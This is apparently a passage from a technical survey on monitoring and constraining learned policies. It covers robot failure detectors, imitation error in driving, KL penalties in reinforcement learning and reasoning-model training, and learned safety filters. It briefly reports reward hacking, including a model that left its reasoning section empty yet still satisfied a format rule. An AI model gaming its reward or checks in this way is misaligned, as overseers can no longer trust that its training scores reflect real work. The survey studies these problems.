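The full method used more than twice as many human actions as SafeDAgger, which may explain part of its lead but probably not all of it. The version with only the risk test used almost as many human actions as the full method but succeeded far less often. A policy that received extra ordinary demonstrations instead of help succeeded in only 24 of 100 attempts.

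The last column is a better measure of the alarms themselves, and SafeDAgger looks better there. Its robot's success rate rose from about a quarter to 17 in 20, so predicted deviation did bring in a person before most failures. But SafeDAgger interrupted that person 4.0 times per run, compared with 1.35 times for ThriftyDAgger. In another experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. SafeDAgger's robots averaged 22.1 requests for help and 3.0 completed tasks, while ThriftyDAgger's averaged 7.9 requests and 9.2 completed tasks.

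ThriftyDAgger still uses deviation to decide when to return control to the robot. The robot resumes once its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is low. Because the person is acting at that point, the system can measure the deviation instead of predicting it.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models are newer robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and can attempt many tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of detecting these models' failures. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs that set off the alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. An alarm that always or never goes off scores 0.5, the same as chance.

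Five of the detectors measure distance in the policy's embeddings, the lists of numbers that its network computes on the way to an action. Researchers usually build such detectors from successful runs alone. Park and colleagues also gave them failed runs, so the score at time $t$ was

$$s_t = d(h_t, \text{successful runs}) - d(h_t, \text{failed runs}),$$

where $h_t$ is the current embedding and $d$ is a distance, or in two of the five detectors the output of a network that plays the same role. The results therefore don't measure pure departure from success. Three other detectors learned directly to tell failed runs from successful ones. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy within each group.

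| Policy and test | Distance, familiar tasks | Distance, new tasks | Trained on failures, familiar tasks | Trained on failures, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.53–0.76 | 0.49–0.64 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.69–0.83 |
| π0, simulated | 0.58–0.79 | 0.46–0.68 | 0.77–0.89 | 0.61–0.89 |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.54–0.64 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.48–0.71 |
| π0.5, real robot with cubes | 0.52–0.70 | 0.47–0.68 | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.91 |
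| π0.5, real robot with kitchen objects | 0.54–0.90 | 0.57–0.84 | 0.78–0.97 | 0.60–0.97 |

With OpenVLA, the worst distance detectors were hardly better than chance, even on familiar tasks. One of the better ones, which scales each direction by how much the recorded runs vary along it, scored 0.67 on familiar tasks and 0.51 on new ones. We would expect this drop if new tasks look unfamiliar whether or not the robot is about to fail.

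Distance predicted failure better in some tests. One distance detector scored 0.90 on familiar kitchen tasks and 0.84 on a new one. On new tasks with π0.5 in simulation, the best distance detector scored 0.70, almost matching the 0.71 of the best detector trained on failures.

Most of a failed run looks normal. A robot may grasp a carrot correctly and only go wrong when it puts the carrot down. The best failure-trained detector, Hide-and-Seek, is therefore trained to push the highest score in a failed run above the highest in a successful one, without anyone marking when the failure began. When Park and colleagues instead labelled every step of a failed run as a failure, balanced accuracy with OpenVLA fell by 19.4 percentage points.

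In one failed run, a robot missed a tin of soup and stopped moving. In another, a robot hit a mug it had just put down. Both runs have the same label, although only the second robot might have broken something. A detector trained on these labels learns to predict unfinished tasks, which is useful to the robot's owner but is different from predicting harm.

### Detectors that learn only from success

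Collecting failures can be dangerous or expensive, and no collection covers every way of failing. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested failure detectors built using only successful runs. Their system, FAIL-Detect, turns the robot's observations or planned actions into a single score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold changes during the task because successful runs vary more at some stages than at others.

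Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These averages use the best of several scores in each case, and nobody would know in advance which score would be best. Alarms often coincided with a visible mistake, such as a part slipping out of the gripper.

False alarms became a problem when conditions changed. On the real robots, Xu and colleagues crumpled a towel and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, or replaced a white or grey towel with a green one. Some detectors, with thresholds set under normal conditions, then marked nearly every run as a failure. Xu and colleagues suggest that it was reasonable to flag some of the successful runs, because the robot was slow or jerky.

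Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, averaged 0.78 across five tasks with a system called FIPER, which also needs no failure data. It differs from a plain distance detector in three ways:

- It looks for unfamiliarity in the policy's own embedding of the camera images and robot position, which leaves out some differences that don't affect the robot's behaviour. One network with fixed random weights processes each embedding, and a second learns to match its output on successful runs. A large mismatch means that the embedding is unfamiliar.
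- It adds up the scores over a short window, because a policy can often recover from one strange image but not from a long series of them.
- It also requires the policy to be uncertain. The system samples many possible actions and measures their entropy, which is high when they are scattered and low when they fall into a few clear groups. A robot that could pass an obstacle on either side isn't uncertain in this sense, even though its possible actions are far apart.

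Unfamiliarity alone predicted failure with an accuracy of 0.67, and uncertainty alone with 0.74. Raising an alarm only when both signals were present caught 91% of failures and left 65% of successful runs without a false alarm. Raising one when either was present caught nearly every failure but left only 5% of successful runs without a false alarm. Uncertainty, the more accurate single signal, doesn't measure distance from demonstrations. Similarly, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that detect inconsistent behaviour and stalled progress.

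Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type, for both their own method and its competitors, using the same tasks on which they report results, so all the scores may be somewhat optimistic.

The narrow tasks also help explain why these results are better than those for the distance detectors in Park and colleagues' study. FAIL-Detect and FIPER each monitored a policy trained for one task, whereas Park and colleagues used a single detector for several tasks and then tried it on new ones. Even among single tasks, accuracy varies widely. In Römer and colleagues' tests, the best score from FAIL-Detect had an accuracy of 0.92 when a robot pushed a chair and 0.55 when it pushed a T-shaped block.

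Both teams can set a threshold that limits false alarms on successful runs in familiar conditions, but they can't guarantee catching any particular share of failures without data on failures. Even an alarm with good accuracy may be impractical if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 1,000 runs and FIPER's average rates apply. The alarm would catch about nine of the failures but also go off in about 350 successful runs, so only one alarm in 39 would come from a run that failed.

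### Imitation error and driving

Researchers often test a driving policy on recordings of human drivers. They measure its displacement error, which is the average distance between the path it plans and the path the person took. In closed-loop tests, the policy drives a simulated car, and its actions affect what happens next. If deviation predicted danger well, policies with smaller displacement errors should drive more safely in closed-loop tests.

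Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for seven systems in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* The system with the smallest displacement error, 0.73, had the second-worst driving score, 37.72. The system with the best driving score, 65.89, had an error of 0.92. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score, which means that smaller errors tend to go with better driving, but the seven pairs they list give only −0.14. Seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the system with by far the largest error had the worst driving score.

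A different score calculated from recordings predicted the driving score much better. It measures whether the planned path would hit anything or leave the road, and how much progress the car would make. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90. But the driving score also rewards finishing the route and penalises slowness, so this doesn't fully show that the score from recordings predicts safety. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, and the collision check only 0.45. The systems differed little on the collision check, scoring between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100.

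*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one policy's plans were from the human path during simulated drives. The median distance was 1.2 m in drives with a collision and 2.0 m in drives that the car completed, the opposite of what we would expect if larger deviations predicted failure. Part of this gap could be an artefact, since a car that completes its route has more time to drift from the human path.

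A second experiment avoids this difficulty by changing the plan in the same situation. The policies often planned jerky paths that a car can't follow accurately, so the team smoothed each path while keeping its endpoint. Smoothing moved the plans of one policy, UniAD, about 3 cm further from the human path on average, but raised its closed-loop score from 27.8 to 37.3 out of 100. It moved the plans of another policy, VaVAM, about 3 cm closer and raised its score from 23.1 to 39.6. The score combines collisions, road departures, comfort and route completion, so it doesn't measure safety alone. Still, these improvements would have been hard to predict from a 3 cm change in displacement error.

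A policy can achieve a low displacement error without seeing the road. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that the measure rewards a model for extrapolating the car's own motion. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a small network achieved state-of-the-art displacement errors on a standard dataset using little more than the car's speed and acceleration. Most recorded driving smoothly continues the motion of the previous second, so a policy can match the human closely and still drive into a pedestrian. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that recordings can't show how errors accumulate, how other drivers would react, or whether the car could recover.

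Closed-loop scores also do not separate harmful failures from harmless ones. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested openpilot, a driver-assistance model used on real roads, in 433 reconstructed scenes. Openpilot scored zero in 247 of them, but only 127 of those zeros came from causing a collision or leaving the road. The scoring rules also give zero to a car that strays four metres or more from the route, even if it hits nothing. In another simulator, openpilot often stalled, which is poor driving by most measures but causes few of the collisions that a safety test is meant to find. Because of the stalling, it completed the smallest share of its routes among seven systems, 22%, yet it had the best no-collision score.

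Gao and colleagues adapted the model partly by imitation. Training it on human recordings, with the route as an added input, reduced the zeros from 247 to 91. In a further stage, a teacher with access to the map corrected the car in situations it had got itself into, which reduced the zeros to about 35. Much of this second reduction came from situations that weren't in the recordings.

### When deviation tracks hazard

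Deviation becomes dangerous when it uses up the room for error. Suppose the reference would leave a margin $m(s)$ before harm occurs in situation $s$, and each unit of deviation uses up $L(s)$ of it. A deviation of size $\epsilon$ then causes harm if

$$\epsilon \ge \frac{m(s)}{L(s)} .$$

If a car drifts 20 cm closer to a parked van than the driver it imitates, it is safe when that driver leaves a metre of space but scrapes the van when the driver leaves 10 cm. A single threshold for deviation works only if the room for error is similar everywhere, as it may be on a simulated track with wide lanes. The same threshold can't suit both a gripper in empty air and a spoon near someone's mouth. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate partly makes up for this, though it estimates the risk of not completing the task rather than the risk of harm.

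The distance also has to include the actions that can cause the harm, such as braking, and the reference has to be safe in the situation at hand. If the reference drivers roll through stop signs, an alarm based on distance would go off for a car that stops.

Distance from the demonstrations also predicts failure only if the policy performs badly in unfamiliar situations, so it becomes less reliable as policies improve. If a robot can fold only white towels, it should call for help when given a green one. Once it can fold towels of any colour, that call is unnecessary, even though the green towel is just as far from the original demonstrations.

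Deviation from demonstrations is more informative for comparing similar policies than for comparing different designs. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of each of two closely related driving models and found a negative correlation between displacement error and closed-loop performance. Read literally, this means that versions closer to the human path drove better. Wang and colleagues also describe Waymo's finding that, within one family of models, imitation loss and closed-loop failure rates fall together as data and computing power increase. The relationship does not hold between families. A developer could therefore reasonably use imitation error to choose between two versions of the same model, but not to decide whether either is safe enough for the road.

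To test whether an alarm predicts harm, testers would have to label runs by what the robot hit, spilled or broke, whether or not it finished the task. The robot studies by Hoque, Park, Xu, Römer and their colleagues all labelled runs by task success instead. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.9 on those labels could still miss the few runs in which someone would have been hurt.

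## When does a closeness rule penalise safe new behaviour?

A false alarm wastes a little of a robot owner's time. A closeness rule applied during training can do more damage, because it may stop the policy from ever learning a harmless or useful behaviour.

### The price of an unlikely action

If the reference takes an action once in a million times, a policy that always takes it is

$$\log \frac{1}{10^{-6}} \approx 13.8 \text{ nats}$$

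from the reference, whether the action is a disaster or a cure.

Suppose a medical program gets a reward of 1 for choosing a cure that the reference would choose once in a million times, and 0 for any other treatment. With a penalty of 0.1 per nat, the best policy chooses the cure about 2% of the time, because $10^{-6}e^{10} \approx 0.022$. With a penalty of 0.05, it chooses the cure 99.8% of the time. If the reward model mistakenly gave the 1 to an equally rare lethal dose instead, the best policy would choose that dose just as often.

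Kaczér and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Besides the harmful examples described earlier, they trained models on harmless tasks with and without a KL penalty. In one task, the arithmetic signs swapped meanings, so a plus sign might mean multiplication.

| Correct answers | Before training | Trained without penalty | Trained with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with the usual signs | 41% | 37% | 48% |
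| Arithmetic with swapped signs (three levels) | 0–1% | 30–38% | 0–1% |
| Questions in Faroese | 0% | 42% | 45% |
| School mathematics, by reinforcement learning | 66% | 91% | 88% |

With the penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped signs. Newness alone doesn't explain this, since the untrained model also got every Faroese question wrong and the penalty did no harm there. Perhaps the model starts out giving almost all its probability to the usual meaning of a plus sign, while its probabilities for Faroese are more spread out. The results for swapped signs come from single runs, and the gap in school mathematics is three questions in a hundred. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much the penalty would hinder realistic tasks.

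Mixing a few examples of good behaviour into the training data worked better than the KL penalty. The examples were chosen because deliberately misaligned models predicted them much less accurately than a well-behaved model did. This reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average, and the models still learned the swapped signs as easily as before, although they gave more incoherent answers than with the KL penalty. Unlike the KL penalty, this method requires knowing which behaviour is harmful.

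### Reasoning models and the KL penalty

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and in 2025 many stopped using a KL penalty for this. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, omits the penalty on the grounds that a reasoning model moves far from its starting point anyway. The system also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. This weakens the main argument for the penalty, that it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate.

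Rules can have loopholes too. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that sometimes left its thinking section empty and still satisfied the required format.

The penalty can also hold training back. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained with a penalty of 0.001 per nat, then trained further both with and without it. With the penalty, the divergence from the reference fell quickly towards zero, and scores on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, improved little after that. The penalty was set to zero for all the released models. Such a small coefficient can matter because the answers are long. At 0.1 nats per token, an answer of 10,000 tokens is 1,000 nats from the reference, which lowers the reward by a full point.

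Other comparisons found smaller effects. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 41.5% on mathematics tests before training, 53.4% after training with the penalty and 54.0% after training without it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports better results with a penalty coefficient of 0.0001 than with 0.001. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several successful projects that omitted the penalty, but Light-R1 and Logic-RL, which it also lists, kept the penalty and improved substantially.

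Some models trained worse without the penalty. The visual-spatial model's training easily collapsed when the team removed it, and a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) studied asynchronous training, in which the model learns from answers produced by slightly outdated copies of itself. This training was unstable with no penalty, but some forms of the penalty kept it stable. *APO* (2025) found that a model for text and images did better on reasoning tasks without the penalty but worse on general tests, and attributed the drop to forgetting.

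### Resetting the reference

A compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with a recent version of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does this because the KL penalty can increasingly dominate training and shrink the policy updates over time.

The formula for the best policy shows how much a reset changes. Each round multiplies an action's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling, so after $n$ rounds that each reach their optimum,

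$$\pi_n(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{n r(a)/\beta} .$$

Training for $n$ rounds with a penalty of $\beta$, and resetting the reference to the current policy after each round, gives the same policy as a single round with a penalty of $\beta/n$. In the medical example with a penalty of 0.1, the first round raises the probability of the cure from one in a million to 2%, and a second round after a reset raises it to 99.8%.

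Even if resets lead to the same policy as a weaker penalty, they can make that policy easier to reach in training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem for which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Basic reinforcement learning first makes other good answers more common, so the average score rises while the best answer becomes exponentially rare. Training then stalls, because an answer that the model almost never gives has almost no effect on the updates. A penalty towards a fixed reference doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak for the policy to end up near the optimum. With resets, each round can use a penalty strong enough to keep the best answer from becoming too rare to affect training.

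An experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) supports the same conclusion. A penalty that shrank in each round did better than a fixed one, and resets did better than both. The paper attributes this to each reset holding the policy near the region where the reward model worked well in the previous round.

### Effects on safety

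All of these results concern capability. They don't show whether models became more harmful when developers dropped the penalty or reset the reference.

The closest measurement comes from *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on harmful requests before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. The share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, but rose by 24.8 points in two models trained instead to imitate worked solutions.

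Individual models varied around this average. On the largest of the five test sets, the share of harmful answers rose by 0.6 to 5.8 percentage points in four of the six models trained by reinforcement learning. It fell sharply only in the other two, which were trained from a mathematics model that had given harmful answers to 62.6% of the requests. The results also don't isolate the effect of removing a KL penalty, because Cho and colleagues kept one in their own training runs, with a coefficient of 0.0001 for models with 7 billion parameters and 0.001 for the one with 32 billion. A direct test would train the same model on the same problems with and without the penalty, then compare its answers to harmful requests.

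Their theory does suggest when distance from the reference would be harmless. Let $s$ be the probability that a given line of reasoning leads to a safe answer, $g$ the probability that it leads to a correct one, and $w = e^{g/\beta}$. For the best policy under the penalty, the share of safe answers changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]} ,$$

where the covariance measures how far safety and correctness go together under the reference. If they are unrelated, the change is zero however far the policy moves. If unsafe reasoning is more often correct, the policy becomes less safe. This is a statement about an ideal policy, and a real network's weights also affect requests that never came up in training.

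### Copying the data's bad habits

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy can stay too close to its training data. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes distribution constraints, which make the policy choose each action as often as it appears in the data, from support constraints, which only require the policy to choose actions that appear in the data.

Suppose the operators of a pump chose a poor setting 95% of the time and a better one 5% of the time, and never tried a third. The better setting is worth one point more than the poor one. With a KL penalty of 1 per nat, the best policy weights each setting by its frequency in the data:

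$$\frac{0.05\,e^{1}}{0.95\,e^{0} + 0.05\,e^{1}} \approx 12.5\% .$$

*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a form of support-constrained policy that leaves out the frequencies. Here, such a policy chooses the better setting $e/(1+e) \approx 73\%$ of the time. Neither policy chooses the third setting, whose value nobody knows.

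Weakening the KL penalty would also make the better setting more common. But in practice a network that models the data gives even untried actions some probability, so a weak penalty might let the policy choose an untried setting whose value is wildly overestimated. *LASER* (2026) notes that divergence penalties may fail to exclude unfamiliar actions or limit improvement over the data. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead sets a minimum probability for an action to count as part of the data and doesn't penalise actions above it.

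An experiment shows how much a policy can gain by not copying everything, although it used a traffic simulator rather than a fixed set of recordings. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained cars to reach their destinations, with a small KL penalty for diverging from a network that imitated 30 minutes of human driving. Replaying the recorded human actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, though errors in reconstructing those actions may partly explain this. In new traffic scenes where every car ran the same policy, cars left the road 15.5% of the time with the imitating network and 6.7% with the trained policy.

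A support constraint isn't a safety rule either. If 1% of the recordings show a dangerous shortcut that scores well, the constraint allows the policy to take it every time. A likelihood-ratio cap of 10 would limit the policy to taking it 10% of the time.

### Emergencies that no demonstration covers

A car meets another vehicle coming towards it in its own lane and can avoid a crash only by driving onto the grass verge. No demonstrator ever had to do this, and the reference policy assigns it a probability of one in a million. Under a likelihood-ratio cap of 10, the learned policy would take the verge at most once in 100,000 such encounters. A limit of 10 nats for that situation would allow it about three times in four.

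The cap therefore allows the fewest escapes, even though it gave the strongest guarantee against new dangers. Its guarantee still holds, but it rules nothing out here, because the reference would almost always crash and the cap only limits harm to ten times the reference's.

A KL limit averaged over all situations would not prevent the manoeuvre. If one situation in a million is like this, always taking the verge in those situations adds only 0.000014 nats to the average. The policy would still have to learn the manoeuvre somewhere, for example in a simulator that includes such encounters.

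Cohen and colleagues point out that even developers with enormous datasets keep encountering unprecedented road conditions. Their imitator asks for help, which would suit a robot that can stop and wait but not a driver with two seconds to react. Rana and colleagues' controller fusion shifts control to a hand-written controller when the learned policy is uncertain, which helps only if that controller can handle the emergency. A safety filter could allow the escape onto the verge, because it checks where an action leads rather than how familiar it is. But it would block the escape too if the engineers had written the edge of the lane into the constraint.

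### When other people rely on the usual behaviour

Sometimes unusual behaviour is dangerous because it is unusual. For example, driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right unless other drivers expect cars to keep right.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky's experiment shows this effect. They used self-play, in which every car in the simulator runs the same policy and learns from meeting copies of itself. When the cars drove among these copies in new scenes, they collided 8.9% of the time without the KL penalty and 6.4% with it. When one car instead drove among recorded human drivers, the rates were 27.3% without the penalty and 14.7% with it. The policy trained without human data had learned to drive among copies of itself and was poorly suited to driving among people.

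Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues repeated the idea with far more simulated driving in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They also tested a model that learned mainly by imitation. The table shows results among recorded human traffic, with realism scored separately.

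| | Self-play only | Self-play with KL penalty | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving data | none | 30 minutes | 52 days |
| Collisions caused by the car | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

The penalty also made collisions less severe. The share of collisions with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the cars left the road more often, and the most human-like model wasn't the safest.

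Some of the benefit may have come from caution rather than predictability. Cars trained with the penalty took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds without it, and they kept longer gaps and gave way at junctions. A reward that discouraged speeding might have achieved some of the same benefit without human data. Recorded drivers can't react, so the tests measure how well a car fits into traffic that never makes room for it. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the cars trained with the penalty still caused collisions 2.1–2.8% of the time.

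The team measured KL divergence by averaging over the human-like network's actions, which mainly penalises giving up human habits and leaves more room for new behaviour alongside them. Suppose a policy spends half its time on an action that the human-like network takes one time in a million, and otherwise drives as before. It is 0.7 nats away by this measure and 6.2 nats away by the usual one.

When other people rely on a convention, staying close to it is part of safety. The relevant reference is then the behaviour that people nearby expect, which may differ from the demonstrations. For example, a policy that perfectly copied a careful British driver would drive on the wrong side of a French motorway, even though its distance from that driver's policy would be zero.

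### When nobody has tried it

The outcome of behaviour far from what was done in the past may also be unknown. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) justifies support constraints on the grounds that the data can't reliably show how good an untried action is.

Suppose a hospital's records cover 10,000 patients with the same illness, of whom three received an unusual drug and recovered. Even if those three were typical patients, the drug's true failure rate could be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Doctors may have avoided the drug because it was dangerous, or only because it was new or expensive, and we can't tell which from its rarity in the records.

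A program that recommended the drug to everyone would be risky, so a closeness rule would be right to hold it back for now. But the risk comes from missing evidence, which a careful trial could supply. If 300 more patients took the drug and all recovered, the highest plausible failure rate would fall to about 1%, but the program's recommendation would still be just as far from what doctors did in the original records.

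## What if the safety constraint has to be learned or is wrong?

A closeness rule keeps the program from prescribing an untried drug because doctors have rarely prescribed it. A safety filter would allow the drug unless a constraint covered its side effects, which may still be unknown. According to Schoellig and colleagues, engineers may know the constraints, the objective and the model of the machine only partly or not at all.

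### How the guarantee fails

In the earlier example, a car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². Suppose a second car with the same brakes follows 15 m behind at the same speed, and its driver takes one second to react. When the filter brakes the first car fully, the second driver reacts too late and hits it at a relative speed of 8 m/s. The proof doesn't rule out this collision, because the constraint covers only the obstacle.

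Adding a second constraint to protect the car behind can leave the filter with no permitted action. The following driver needs 45 m to stop, including reaction time, so the front car has to take at least 30 m to stop. If the filter first applies this constraint when the obstacle is 28 m away, every action leads to a collision with either the obstacle or the car behind. The engineers have to compute the safe set for both constraints together, so that the car starts braking earlier.

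Constraints can also conflict with the limits of the machine. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) simulates lane keeping on roads that could be icy. It excludes the standard barrier condition as a comparison because the controller would have had no solution under that condition.

A guarantee also fails if the model is wrong, as with the wet road in the earlier braking examples, or if part of the state is hidden, as with the misread distance. Engineers can measure a road's grip or a sensor's error, but they may not know which errors to look for if a network has learned both the state and the dynamics from camera images.

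### Are prohibitions easier to state than objectives?

One objection to using constraints is that people who can't write down a correct reward may be no better at writing down a correct constraint. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) treats the two tasks as similar. A policy can also learn to exploit a gap in a constraint, just as it can exploit an error in a reward. For example, a delivery robot that earns points for speed and is forbidden to hit people may learn to cut through flower beds.

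The usual reply is that a few prohibitions are easier to state than a whole objective. An objective has to weigh every outcome against the others. Suppose the robot earns one point per minute saved and loses 100 points per collision. A shortcut that saves two minutes with a 1% chance of a collision gains two points and loses one on average, so the robot takes it. A constraint that caps the chance of a collision at 0.1% rules out the shortcut however much time it saves.

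Prohibitions also carry over between tasks. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't spill boiling water on anyone, whatever it is cooking. And people can often recognise a failure they couldn't score. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that labelling a camera image as a failure or not is far easier than saying how close the robot is to failing.

This reply works well for collisions and spills, which come in few kinds and are easy to recognise. It works less well for chatbots, because whether an explanation of a drug dose is harmful can depend on who is asking and why. It also doesn't help with a harm that nobody has thought to prohibit.

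### Learning from labelled failures

Spilled drinks and toppled blocks are easy to see but hard to describe in an equation. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore learns the constraint from images that people have labelled safe or unsafe. A network called a world model compresses each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how these numbers change when the robot acts. A classifier learns from these labels which latent states are failures. Reachability analysis then works backwards from the failures, as it does for the braking car, but uses the world model's predictions instead of known equations.

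*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user choose the constraint while the robot is running by supplying an image of what to avoid. A calibrated threshold determines how similar a state must be to that image to count as a failure.

These methods don't need an equation for the failure, but they still need recorded examples of it and accurate predictions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how the predictions can go wrong. They trained a world model without any examples of a simulated car entering one of two forbidden areas. When the model had to predict what would happen there, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside the area. A filter that relies on this prediction would let the car drive in.

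### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

Seo and colleagues address this by also counting unreliable predictions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure their disagreement $u$ as the entropy of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. For a coin toss, if every network gives heads and tails equal probability, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. If half the networks give heads a probability of 1 and the other half give tails a probability of 1, $u$ is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. So $u$ increases with missing knowledge but not with ordinary randomness.

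With $\ell$ for the classifier's output, which is negative for a known failure, and $\epsilon$ for the largest acceptable disagreement, the combined constraint is

$$\min\{\ell,\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\} \ge 0 ,$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. Reachability analysis then finds actions that avoid both known failures and unfamiliar situations. This is more useful than an alarm that goes off once the robot is already in an unfamiliar situation.

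In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Labelled failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Anything unlike successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% |
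| Labelled failures and unfamiliar predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The combined filter halved the failures, but one run in five still failed. It overrode about 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the filter that used only labelled failures. A version that counted ordinary randomness as unfamiliarity reduced failures slightly further, to 18%, but left 28% of runs unfinished.

The results depend on the threshold $\epsilon$. Seo and colleagues set it so that few familiar recordings would exceed it, which limits false alarms but not missed dangers. In a test with a simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 made the filter wrongly reject 15% of safe states instead of 7%. Seo and colleagues also warn that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations, so agreement between the networks doesn't prove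 that a prediction is right.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that adapts while the robot is running. It compares each predicted latent state with the one the robot then observes, and after large errors it considers a wider range of possible states and assumes the worst of them. This makes the filter more cautious after a large error, but it helps only if the robot survives that error.

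### A hazard missing from the learned state

A latent state can also leave out the hazard. World models learn to predict their own next latent state, and they can do this well without representing an obstacle that is visible in the image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studied this in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. The filter received camera images and the ball's position and speed, but only the images showed the block.

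They used held-out examples to set each filter's threshold so that the filter should accept a hazardous action at most 2% of the time. They then compared three sources for the filter's state.

| Source of the filter's state | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels as well | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
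| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters stayed at about 2% overall, but the one based on the plain world model accepted 15.3% of the actions that were hazardous because of the block. Most hazards involved walls, which the filter could detect from the ball's position, so the average hid its failure to detect the block. An average divergence can similarly hide a large change in a small group of medical questions.

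To confirm the cause, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter based on the plain world model gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116.

They also prove how cautious such a filter has to be. Suppose we group similar latent states and actions into cells, and cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe examples and $b_j$ hazards. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject every hazard only by refusing every cell that contains one. It then refuses at least this share of the safe examples:

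$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j} .$$

With 100 groups of latent states, this share was 96–97% for the plain world model and 44–46% for the separate network. The trained filters refused fewer safe actions because they could make different decisions within a group and let a few hazards through.

With the separate network, the ball reached the goal as often as it did without a filter, and only 7% of runs ended against a wall or the block, down from 48%. These results come from one maze and one world model. The 2% guarantee is also limited to hazards like those in the calibration data, which came from random actions, and a planner may propose different actions.

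### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

Recording failures can be dangerous, so other methods, known as constraint inference or inverse constraint learning, try to infer the constraint from safe demonstrations. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* starts with expert demonstrations and a known reward. If a policy that maximises the reward does something the expert never does, that action is probably forbidden.

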